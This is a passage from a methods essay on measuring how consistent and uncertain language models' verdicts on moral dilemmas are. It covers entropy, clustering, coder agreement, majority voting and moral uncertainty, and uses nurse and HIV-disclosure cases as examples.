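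The effect can be large even for simple facts. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence naming Paris as the capital. Standard entailment models gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.29, where 1 means full agreement. *SeSE* (2025) reports that DeBERTa, the small network that Kuhn and colleagues used, also judges poorly whether a long answer supports a short claim.

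Conditional verdicts cause a different problem. "No" implies "No, unless her father asked for secrecy", but the second answer doesn't imply the first because it allows an exception, so the test separates them, which is logically correct. If the father never asked for secrecy, though, both answers give the same verdict on this case, and a score for how predictable the model's verdict is should count them together. A researcher who wants to know how the model would judge similar cases should keep them apart.

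Simpler methods can also misgroup answers that include conditions. "Yes, but only if her father asked for secrecy" and "No, unless her father asked for secrecy" mean nearly the same thing, yet a program that checks only the first word will record them as opposites.

Answers can also differ in the strength of their verdict. "The nurse ought to lie" implies "The nurse may lie" but not the reverse, so a perfect two-way entailment test would separate them, though actual models may not. *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021) tested a neural network on pairs of contract clauses that differed in whether a party "shall" or "may" do something. For a considerable number of pairs, the network found entailment in both directions, which would put a duty and a permission in the same cluster. The network is old and contracts are not moral advice, but the result shows an error to check for.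 *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if one normative sentence follows from others.

A looser rule that merges answers unless they contradict each other would fix the problem with length, because "No" would join "No, because she would stop trusting the staff". But it would also merge "may lie" with "ought to lie", since they don't contradict each other, and an answer that gives no verdict could join almost any cluster.

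### Similarity without clusters

A program can give every pair of answers a similarity score between 0 and 1 and summarise all the scores, instead of sorting the answers into clusters. The method in *Generating with Confidence*, as McCabe and colleagues describe it, does this by computing the number of groups, which need not be a whole number. It treats each answer as a node in a graph and weights the link between two answers by the average of the probabilities that each entails the other. It then computes the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph.

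If the answers form two equally large groups, with a similarity of 1 within each group and *s* between them, the count is 2 / (1 + *s*). It is 2 when the groups have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Two groups that share a verdict but give different reasons might have a similarity of 0.5, and they would count as 1.33 groups.

This is an attractive way to handle partial agreement, but the count is accurate only if the similarities are. Hoche and colleagues tested a sentence encoder, which turns each text into a vector and compares the vectors. When they changed only the key fact in correct answers, the original and altered versions had an average similarity of 0.91. With *s* = 0.91, two equal-sized groups of opposing answers would count as 1.05 groups, or almost complete agreement. "It is wrong to lie to her" and "It is not wrong to lie to her" would probably also get a high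 similarity, because they share nearly all their words.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* tries to reduce the problem by attaching the question to every answer and using an encoder trained to separate different meanings. The method is designed for short factual answers. Hoche and colleagues trained a new encoder to recognise when two answers state the same fact. Replacing the usual comparison tools with this encoder improved existing uncertainty methods in 120 of 126 tests.

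The encoder's training data came from questions with an answer key. A model answered each question several times, a second model marked the answers, and the encoder learned to place correct answers close together and incorrect ones far from them. This training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. Nobody can mark answers about the nurse this way, and the assumption fails if several verdicts are acceptable. The trained encoder would still run on moral answers, but would compare them by a standard learned from trivia.

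### What SaGE measures

SaGE, the consistency score that Bonagiri and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a graph measure built for moral questions. It works as follows:

1. Have a language model write five paraphrases of a question, and discard poor ones.
2. Ask the target model each paraphrase.
3. Have a model turn each question and answer into a "rule of thumb", a short general principle such as "You shouldn't lie to patients' families."
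4. Convert the rules into vectors and compute the similarity of every pair.
5. Combine the similarities into one score, which is supposed to be higher for more consistent models.

For the last step, let *sᵢ* be the sum of rule *i*'s similarities to the others, and *pᵢ* its share of the total over all *n* rules. With λ as the average similarity, the published formula is

SaGE = 1 − I / ln *n*, where I = λ Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

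This formula can't have produced the published results. The logarithm of a share is negative, so I is negative too, and every score would be above 1, but the reported scores run from 0.24 to 0.68. The paper's general definition of graph entropy has a minus sign that is missing here, but restoring it would give more similar rules lower scores, the reverse of what a consistency score should do. If all the rules are identical, λ is 1, the entropy is ln *n*, and SaGE is 0. If the rules have almost nothing in common, λ is close to 0 and SaGE is close to 1.

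*Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the work, uses distances instead of similarities, which makes the score run in the right direction. It reports the same two figures for answers from GPT models, 0.641 and 0.681, so the calculations behind both papers probably used distances. The early version gives the higher score to GPT-4, while the later one gives it to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

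Even with distances, the score has little to do with the entropy of verdicts. Take five rules that are either identical (distance 0) or unrelated (distance 1), and keep the division by ln *n*:

| Split of the five rules | Average similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The score stays close to the average similarity because the entropy term measures how evenly the distances are shared among the rules, and they are usually shared fairly evenly. The score therefore has the same weaknesses as the similarities. If opposed rules had a similarity of 0.91, as in Hoche and colleagues' test, a 3–2 split would score 0.95.

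Even a perfectly consistent model would probably score below 1. In the early version, the paraphrased questions themselves scored only 0.860, although they were supposed to mean the same thing. It is therefore better to compare the top score of 0.681 with 0.860 than with 1.

Bonagiri and colleagues compared SaGE's scores with the judgements of annotators, who decided whether pairs of answers to 500 questions meant the same thing. The correlation was 0.592 when SaGE used the rules of thumb and 0.561 when it used the answers directly, compared with 0.522 for BERTScore, a standard similarity measure. SaGE therefore tracks sameness of meaning to some extent, and the rules help slightly. But the annotators judged whole answers, and the rules mix verdicts with reasons. In the nurse case, two answers with the verdict "no" could produce different rules, such as "Don't deceive people" and "Don't damage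 trust in the staff".

A low SaGE score therefore doesn't show that a model's verdicts vary. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares only the verdicts and finds five recent model families far more consistent: each gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Newer models and a narrower definition of "the same" could both account for the difference. Ten pairs is also a very small sample, and the 95% intervals extend about 20 percentage points either way.

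### Fixed categories and transcription

The simplest way to control which answers count as the same is to set the categories in advance. The model can choose a category itself, as in most of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments, which use five blame categories. This makes the answers easy to count, but the list of options becomes part of the question and can change the answer.

Alternatively, the model can answer freely, and a second model can then record the verdict. In Huang's study, the second model recorded which of the two courses of action the first model chose, or "no clear commitment", and noted refusals separately. It had to report the decision in the text without judging the dilemma.

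| Tool | What it treats as the same | Main weakness on moral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | Answers that imply each other | Splits answers that differ only in length or reasons |
| Similarity graph | Nothing; it uses degrees of similarity | Can rate opposite verdicts as close |
| Fixed categories | Answers with the same chosen label | The labels can influence the answer |
| Transcription | Answers with the same recorded verdict | Often unclear whether an answer commits |

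Transcription is usually the best choice for moral answers because the researcher can state exactly what to record. A transcriber can fill in separate fields for the verdict, its strength, any conditions, the main reason and the recommended act. The researcher can then compute every entropy in the nurse table from the same twenty answers and choose whichever fits the target.

The field for strength needs particular care because a transcriber might record a firm verdict as weak if it lacks words such as "must", "should" and "have to". Hart (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, found that AI-generated text uses these words less than people do, so an answer may express a firm duty in mild language. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that models are more likely to classify a sentence as stating an obligation if it contains such words. Neither work tested transcription of verdicts, but together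 they suggest this risk.

### Checking that coders agree

Whoever assigns the labels, another coder should label some of the answers independently. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the coders would match if each assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

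Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people label 100 free-form answers, including extra ambiguous ones. They agreed on the five blame categories 66.1% of the time. The reported κ of 0.57 implies chance agreement of about 21%. When the only question was whether the narrator was to blame, agreement rose to 88.7% and κ to 0.76. Most disagreements were at the boundaries between categories, such as whether the narrator alone was at fault or everyone was.

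Coding errors can look like uncertainty in the model. If twenty answers all mean the same but the coder puts two of them in a neighbouring category, the model appears to split 90/10, with an entropy of 0.33. Coarser categories reduce this problem but also hide the difference between blaming one person and blaming everyone.

Huang's two judge models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, with a κ of 0.985. In 22,471 cases where both found a commitment, they never recorded opposite verdicts. Swapping the order of the options changed none of 2,257 committed transcriptions, and using neutral labels changed none of 1,123. The transcribed verdicts had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' separate numerical ratings of the same dilemmas.

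Huang's task was much easier, so this doesn't show that model judges are more reliable than people. Huang's judges labelled answers to a request to choose between two named courses, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva's coders had to sort open advice into five categories. Two models could also make the same mistakes. Huang partly addressed this by checking 120 of the hardest cases without seeing the judges' labels. Huang agreed almost perfectly with both judges on the direction of the verdict. On whether the answer committed to a verdict at all, agreement was 87.9% with one judge and 78.3% with the other (κ of 0.80 and 0.66).

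All 159 disagreements between the judges were also about commitment. That is under 1% of the answers, but few answers were uncommitted. Huang's totals imply that the judges disagreed on about 40% or more of the answers in which at least one of them found no clear commitment. The non-verdict label is therefore the least reliable, and it also affects the nurse score most. The entropy is 0.20 if a coder reads the single non-verdict as a "no", 0.33 if the coder reads it as a "yes", and 0.39 if it stays a non-verdict.

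Kappa can mislead when nearly all answers are the same. Suppose two coders each label 19 of the same 20 answers "no" and one a non-verdict, but they choose different answers as the non-verdict. They agree on 18 of 20, or 90%, yet chance agreement is 90.5%, so κ is slightly below zero. Kappa is better computed over many questions and reported with the raw agreement and the table of disagreements.

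### Dividing by the number of clusters

The maximum entropy for K clusters is ln K, which is 0.69 for two clusters, 1.10 for three and 1.61 for five. Researchers often divide by this maximum to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1, but its meaning depends on how they choose K.

Normalising entropy by log K, where K is the number of clusters observed, can make a model look more certain when it gives an extra kind of answer. Ten "yes" and ten "no" answers have an entropy of 0.69 and a normalised entropy of 1. If one "no" becomes a non-verdict, the entropy rises to 0.86, but K rises from two to three and the normalised entropy falls to 0.78. For a unanimous batch, K is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

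The observed K also depends on the number of samples. McCabe and colleagues calculate that if there are more than four possible clusters and their shares follow Zipf's law, a common pattern of decline, ten samples are expected to miss at least one cluster. A larger batch would contain more clusters, which would make the divisor larger.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoid these problems by fixing K at 5, the number of blame categories. But when only two of the five verdicts are plausible, an even split between them scores just 0.43, which looks moderate even though the model is maximally divided between the two. DeepSeek V3's mean normalised entropy was 0.157 over 15 samples per dilemma, about what it would have been if one verdict in every batch had differed from the other 14. GPT-4.1's mean was 0.043.

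Reporting entropy in nats, together with the cluster sizes, avoids having to choose K. Anyone who needs a normalised score should fix K before seeing the answers and say whether K includes non-verdicts.

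## Taking a majority vote

Once the answers are in clusters, the obvious next step is to return the largest cluster as the model's answer. This self-consistency vote brought large gains in arithmetic. There is a good argument for using it on factual questions, though it sometimes fails even there. On contested moral questions, nobody can check most of the argument's premises.

### The argument for voting

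The right answer can win the vote even when most samples are wrong, provided the correct samples agree and the wrong ones are spread over different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. If its other samples split evenly between seven wrong answers, each of those gets 10% of the vote, and the right answer wins with 30%.

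With only two options, the right one needs more than half the votes. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this case in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that one option is correct whatever the voters think, and it has two further conditions, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, state as follows:

- Independence: the voters have independent probabilities of being right.
- Competence: these probabilities are above 1/2 and the same for every voter.

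If both conditions hold, larger groups are more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For 11 voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(11, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 6 to 11,

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 11. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 such voters is right 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right 25% of the time, and adding voters makes things worse.

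In 2001, List and Goodin extended the theorem to more than two options. Their version only requires a voter to be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, so it covers the model that is right 30% of the time.

### Why the two conditions conflict

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that no single way of understanding the probabilities makes both conditions plausible. Suppose an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in a CCTV recording. The jurors will tend to make the same mistake, so across trials in general their votes are not independent. If we consider only trials with this recording, the remaining differences between jurors, such as how attentive they are, may well be independent. But in those trials each juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

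Language models are an extreme case of this. For a fixed prompt, the samples are independent because each comes from a fresh run, but the model's chance of being right varies from question to question. Suppose it is right in 80% of samples on two-thirds of the questions and in 20% of samples on the rest. A vote of 11 samples is then almost always right on the easier questions and almost always wrong on the harder ones. Overall, the vote is right on 66% of the questions, compared with 75% if the model had the same average chance, 60%, on every question. Taking more samples cannot raise the 66% above 67%.

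Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a model's preferences among wrong answers explain real cases where a wrong answer wins the vote. They estimated these preferences for each question from some of the model's runs, simulated independent draws with the same preferences, and checked whether the draws agreed with each other as often as answers from the model's other runs did. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on hard multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on competition mathematics, but those samples were collected differently, which may explain the gap. So wrong samples mostly agree because the model favours a particular wrong answer to that question.

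### Where voting fails with an answer key

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call the vote a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most frequent answer. They conclude that consensus without labels can certify that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. For both models they tested, wrong answers outvoted right ones on more than a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

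Voting can raise average accuracy even when it makes a right answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. The averages still rose because the gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses on the majority.

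Those models were weak, and reasoning models make fewer mistakes. But the mistakes they do make are more alike, according to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The experiment used two sizes of the model Qwen3, which can run with or without a reasoning phase, so the comparison holds the model's weights fixed. Each version answered every problem eight times. If *n* of the answers to a problem are wrong and *nₐ* of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the collision index is

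C = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

C is the probability that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. If three of five wrong answers are 12 and two are 15, C is (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4. It would be 0 if all five differed and 1 if all five were the same.

The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.13. The table gives the results for the smaller model, along with the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right.

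| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Mostly wrong problems, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11% | 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 80% | 17% |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 31% | 6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21% | 15% |

The evidence for the rise is that the differences were consistently in the same direction, although four of the ten had confidence intervals that included zero. The gain in accuracy offset the rise. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning cut the share of problems that models got wrong most of the time from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Giving more weight to confident samples did not significantly improve on a plain vote in any of 280 tests.

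If a moral question has a correct answer and only two possible verdicts, such as "permissible" and "wrong", the collision index is always 1 because only one verdict is incorrect.

Some errors repeat in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which 15 samples and the greedy answer all gave the same wrong answer, then tested how well semantic entropy told these errors from right answers. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROC was 0.36–0.54, and below chance in six of the eight cases. On errors that varied between samples, it was 0.82–0.92. The poor result is almost true by definition, since answers that never vary have an entropy near zero, while some right answers vary a little. It's more worrying that larger models made about as many of these repeated errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, though they made far fewer other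 errors.

Repeated errors matter most when many people share the mistake. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55–0.60 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, for four models with up to seven billion parameters. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.80–0.94, but these classifiers needed answers labelled as correct or incorrect, and nobody has such labels for contested moral questions. If a moral mistake is common in a model's training text, the model may well repeat it as reliably as a misconception about history.

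### What a vote does without a key

A vote still estimates which verdict the model gives most often. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes voting as a way to estimate the "true answer distribution" from random draws, where "true" refers to the model's own distribution. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) defines the majority answer as the one with the highest total probability over all lines of reasoning at a given temperature. Changing the temperature can therefore change the winner, as it did in the earlier example with four lines of reasoning.

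Voting also makes the output more repeatable. The table shows this for a model with two possible verdicts.

| Model's true split | Two single answers agree | A vote of 11 returns the leading verdict | Two votes of 11 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 68% | 99% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 52% | 75% | 63% |
| 55/45 | 51% | 63% | 54% |

The 75% in the middle row matches the figure in Condorcet's example, but here it is the chance that the vote returns the verdict the model is most likely to give, which may be wrong.

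Voting could improve the hospital advice service described earlier. With an 80/20 split, two identical requests would get different verdicts 32% of the time with single answers, but only about 2% of the time with votes. However, if the leading verdict is wrong, voting would give nearly every patient the wrong advice, instead of four in five.

The improvement applies only to requests with the same wording. The earlier model nearly always answers "wrong" under three wordings but rarely under a fourth. If the service took a separate vote for each wording, it would almost always return "wrong" for the three and "permissible" for the fourth, so patients who used the fourth wording would get the opposite advice from the others even more often than before. Pooling samples from all four wordings before the vote avoids this if the service rewrites each patient's request in all four ways.

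### Samples are not independent advisers

A lopsided vote would be strong evidence if it came from a panel of independent advisers who were each right more often than not. Suppose 11 such advisers, each right 60% of the time, split 8–3 on a question where both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The majority leads by five votes, so the odds that it is right are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%.

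An 8–3 split among samples from one model doesn't support the same calculation. All 11 samples reflect the same training data and later adjustments, so whatever pushes the model towards a mistaken verdict affects every sample. The split shows only which way the model probably leans, and turning that into a probability that the verdict is correct would require an answer key.

Asking several different models is better, but their errors aren't fully independent either. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's repeated errors were also repeated errors of another. But Zhang and colleagues cite an audit of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. The figures are compatible because the 9.6% is a share of all the first model's repeated errors, including those on questions the other model got right. Neither figure measures how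 much models' errors on moral questions overlap.

Some critics of jury theorems object that political choices often have no correct answer for a vote to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that whether there is one depends on how one asks the question and on one's views about the nature of ethics. Even without a correct answer, a democratic vote can be justified because it gives each person's view a fair say. This justification doesn't apply to a vote among samples, which are not people with a claim to be heard.

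### How grouping can decide the winner

In an invented case, a man with untreated HIV refuses to tell his wife, and a researcher asks a model whether his doctor may tell her. Of 20 sampled answers, 9 are that telling her would be wrong, 6 that it is permissible but not required, and 5 that it is obligatory.

"Wrong" has the most votes, with 9 of the 20 answers. But an obligatory act is also permissible, so the other 11 answers all allow the doctor to tell the wife. If the researcher merges the "permissible" and "obligatory" clusters, "permissible" wins 11–9. The researcher could also take separate votes on whether telling her is wrong and whether it is obligatory. "Not wrong" wins 11–9, and "not obligatory" wins 15–5. Together, these results make telling her permissible but optional, which was the answer in only 6 of the 20 samples.

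A similar problem affects theories of moral uncertainty, which are about how to act when unsure what is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses the rule of following whichever moral theory one finds most likely. Someone who is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a rival theory would follow utilitarianism. If she then notices that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and is 30% confident in each, she would follow the rival instead, even though both versions recommend the same act.

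They point out that counting support for options instead of theories removes this dependence. With sampled verdicts, the researcher still has to define the options, which should depend on the decision being made. If the doctor wants to know only whether she may tell the wife, there are two options and the split is 11–9 in favour. If she also needs to know whether she must, the three-way count is more informative, and naming "wrong" as the winner would mislead her. The researcher should choose the options before looking at the answers.

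### What is at stake

A majority vote counts every verdict equally, no matter how bad a wrong decision would be. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object to the same feature in a rule they call My Favorite Option, which recommends whichever option is most likely to be permissible. Suppose someone is 51% confident in a view on which option A is permissible and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% confident in a view on which A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. The rule recommends A, but they think choosing A would be reckless, because it risks a grave wrong to avoid a slight one when the two are almost equally likely.

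They propose instead to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how good an option is according to a moral theory. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formula

EC(*A*) = Σ *c*ₜ(*A*) × P(*t*),

where P(*t*) is the agent's credence in theory *t* and *c*ₜ(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* according to that theory.

Suppose that in the HIV case, 16 of 20 samples give the verdict that telling the wife is wrong and 4 that it is obligatory. Suppose also that telling her is worth −10 on the majority view, because it breaches confidence, that silence is worth −100 on the minority view, because it leaves her at risk, and that all other outcomes are worth 0. If we treat the shares of samples as credences, telling her has an expected value of 0.8 × −10 = −8 and silence has an expected value of 0.2 × −100 = −20. Telling her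 is therefore the better option by expected value, even though silence wins the vote 16–4. With two verdicts, this happens whenever the ratio of the minority's stakes to the majority's is larger than the ratio of majority to minority votes, which is 4 to 1 here.

The main argument for weighing stakes is that we already do it when we are uncertain about facts. A doctor takes a 20% chance of a fatal reaction seriously even though the patient will probably have no reaction. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that we should treat moral uncertainty the same way. Someone may be unsure whether to eat chicken and not know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences matter morally. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could decide sensibly.

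This is difficult to apply to a language model because its samples are not moral theories with credences. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord assume that the agent has well-defined credences, but the share of samples giving each verdict depends on the temperature. If the verdict is a one-token choice, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns the 80/20 split into 94/6. With the same stakes, telling the wife then scores −9.4 and silence −5.9, so the recommendation reverses even though the model and the case have not changed.

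A sampled verdict also lacks a choiceworthiness function. Two samples with the verdict "wrong" may rest on different principles and differ over how serious the wrong is. The researcher could ask for a seriousness rating from 0 to 100 with each sample, but a 50 may not mean the same thing in two answers based on different theories. Weighting the verdicts by these ratings may also count the stakes twice. If a sample's verdict is that telling the wife is obligatory because her life is at risk, that verdict already takes into account both the danger to her and the breach of confidence.

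This objection seems to me a good reason not to compute an expected value from sample shares, but it doesn't justify deciding by majority vote. Choosing the most frequent verdict also treats the shares as measures of how plausible each verdict is, and it assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. A better use of the samples is to collect the considerations they contain, including what each side thinks is at stake. The doctor can then weigh these using her own credences.

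### When to report the distribution

A majority vote makes sense when a system has to act on one verdict, consistent treatment matters, and a mistake in either direction would be about equally bad. A filter that sorts forum posts by whether they break a civility rule might be an example. When a person will make the decision, reporting how the samples split is usually better.

The split is especially important when the vote is close. According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), the number of samples needed to find the leading answer grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the shares of the two most common answers. For two verdicts, 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples are enough to keep the chance of picking the wrong leader below δ. With δ at 5%, that is about 600 samples for a 55/45 split and 15,000 for a 51/49 split. With 20 samples, the 95% interval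 for the leading share excludes an even split only if the vote is at least 15–5.

If the winning verdict depends on the wording, the temperature or the grouping, the report should give the split under each setting. Even when one verdict clearly wins, the report should include a rare verdict if ignoring it could do serious harm. For example, if a warning about danger to the wife's life appears in four of twenty samples, it is worth showing to the doctor.

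For the original HIV case, a useful report would read, "Of 20 answers from this model, 9 called telling her wrong, 6 called it optional and 5 called it obligatory." It should also give the main reasons for each verdict. Counts labeled "from this model" are safer than percentages alone, since a reader could easily mistake "45% wrong" for a probability or a poll result.

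## Testing the score without an answer key

A doctor who reads that a model's answers on the HIV case split 9–6–5 may wonder whether such splits are useful. For trivia, a researcher could answer with an AUROC. Without an answer key, the best substitute is to consider each quantity that entropy might estimate and test something that should be true if it does. If entropy estimates the chance of a mistake, it should be lower on easy questions than on hard ones. If it estimates human disagreement, it should be high where people are divided. If it estimates predictability, it should forecast which verdicts change when someone rewords the question.

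### Easy cases against hard ones

MoralChoice contains easy cases and dilemmas. A researcher can compute the entropy for each and pair every easy case with every dilemma. The test score is the share of pairs in which the dilemma has the higher entropy, counting ties as half. This is an AUROC for separating hard questions from easy ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones, so people must agree on which questions are easy but not on the answers to the hard ones.

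Scherrer and colleagues found that, as expected, the 2023 models usually made the commonsense choice in easy cases and were less certain about the dilemmas. A few small models were uncertain about both.

Newer models' answers vary less between samples, which leaves less for entropy to measure. Sauter and Schirmer tested models only on dilemmas, without easy cases for comparison. They counted how often a model chose the rule-breaking action in 40–60% of its samples, which is close to an even split. Across 108 dilemmas, this happened 5.8% of the time on average for the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 14.1% for the open models. Suppose a model is unanimous on every easy case and on 80% of the dilemmas. Its test score is then 0.60, because 20% of the pairs are in the right order and the rest are ties, which count as half. Entropy never ranks an easy case as more uncertain than a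 dilemma for this model, but it can't distinguish 80% of the dilemmas from easy cases.

Failing the test would count against using entropy to estimate the chance of a mistake, unless the model really is wrong about easy cases as often as hard ones. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model that repeats stock answers would also pass. Training text condemns torture often enough for the model to give the same answer consistently, but it has no stock answer to an unfamiliar dilemma, so entropy would measure how familiar an answer is from training.

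Models may also have stock answers on contested subjects. When Sauter and Schirmer made descriptions of a patient's agony more vivid in cases of assisted death, people's choices shifted but most models' choices did not. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the models' lack of change to safety training. If safety training makes a model give the same verdict on assisted dying every time, its low entropy doesn't mean the question is easy.

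The test questions may also have been in the models' training data. That data extends past the publication of MoralChoice for 21 of the 22 models, although Sauter and Schirmer found no sign that its scenarios were widely discussed online.

A better test set would vary topic and difficulty separately. Whether a doctor may kill a healthy patient to inherit her house is an easy question, but it shares much of its vocabulary with the euthanasia debate. Whether to tell a friend, the night before an audition, that she sings badly sounds trivial but may divide people. If entropy is high for the first question and low for the second, it probably reflects vocabulary rather than difficulty.

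### Comparing the spread with people's

Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Each person saw one of four versions of each dilemma, so about 33 people answered each version. The table compares the model's and people's answers on the original versions. "Near even" means that 30–70% of the answers were for breaking the rule. "Agreement" is the share of dilemmas on which the model's and people's answers fell in the same class (mostly for breaking the rule, mostly against, or in between).

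| | Near even | Agreement | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | | |
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | 50–65% | 0.30–0.35 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50% | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | at most 20% | 0.45–0.50 | 1.66–1.84 |
| Four GPT models, up to GPT-5.1 | at most 20% | 0.40–0.65 | 2.17–3.44 |

People were close to evenly split on 12 of the 20 dilemmas, while the more recent Claude and GPT models were on at most four. The spread of these models' answers therefore greatly underestimates human disagreement. Sauter and Schirmer queried the models in November 2025, and later models may differ.

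The two old 7-billion-parameter models matched the overall human spread but agreed little with people on individual dilemmas, so Sauter and Schirmer attribute the models' indecision to noise. Some of Llama 2's apparent hesitation could also come from how the procedure handled invalid answers. When a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, the procedure recorded an even split for that form, and Llama 2 had by far the most refusals and invalid answers.

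Cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over people's answers, is also a poor guide here. A coin gives each option a probability of 0.5, so its cross-entropy is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 whatever people answer. The lowest cross-entropy for any of the 22 models was 0.74, so a coin scores better than all of them if the models' figures are in nats, as they appear to be.

A fair comparison between the model and people has to go question by question. A researcher could rank the questions by the entropy of people's answers, rank them again by the entropy of the model's answers, and correlate the two rankings. Answering by coin flip fails this test because the entropy is the same for every question.

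The survey is an imperfect standard. Most participants were European (86%) and under 35 (71%), and the instructions told them to follow their first intuition. Each person answered a dilemma only once, so the survey can't separate indecision from disagreement. With 33 people, the 95% interval around an even split extends about 17 percentage points either way, which is adequate for counting near-even dilemmas but rough for ranking them.

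Smaller panels are much worse for this test. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three annotators label 100 everyday dilemmas. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.92 for which option was better for the person described and 0.71 for whether that person played a good, bad or neutral role. Agreement was weaker on the more evaluative question, but neither figure measures agreement about what to do. The annotators also chose an action for each dilemma, but a majority vote settled the label, which removes the disagreement this test needs.

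Keeping the individual votes would help only a little, because three people would all agree 25% of the time on a question that splits the public evenly, and 52% of the time on one that splits it 80/20.

### Does adding noise help?

If models have too little spread, one remedy is to make them more random. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tried this on 32 open models with cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They used dropout, which randomly disables some of a model's internal connections while it runs. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly instead of drawing samples.

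Even without dropout, the models' confidence didn't match people's. People strongly prefer to spare the larger group but are very uncertain whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both questions.

Dropout raised what Kwon and colleagues call total entropy. They calculate it by averaging the probability of "1" over many scenarios and taking the entropy of that average, so it is not the entropy of the answers to one question. As with wordings, the total splits into the average entropy within a scenario and a term for differences between scenarios. Only the term for differences between scenarios rose significantly.

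Suppose a model picks the first case with a probability of 0.9 in each of two scenarios. The total entropy is 0.33 nats, all of it within scenarios. If dropout changes the probability to 0.1 in the second scenario, the average probability becomes 0.5 and the total entropy rises to 0.69 nats, but the model is as confident about each scenario as before. A consistency score for a single question corresponds to the within-scenario entropy, which hasn't changed, so the experiment doesn't show that dropout makes individual verdicts less certain. Dropout may have weakened a tendency such as picking the same case number regardless of who is in the road.

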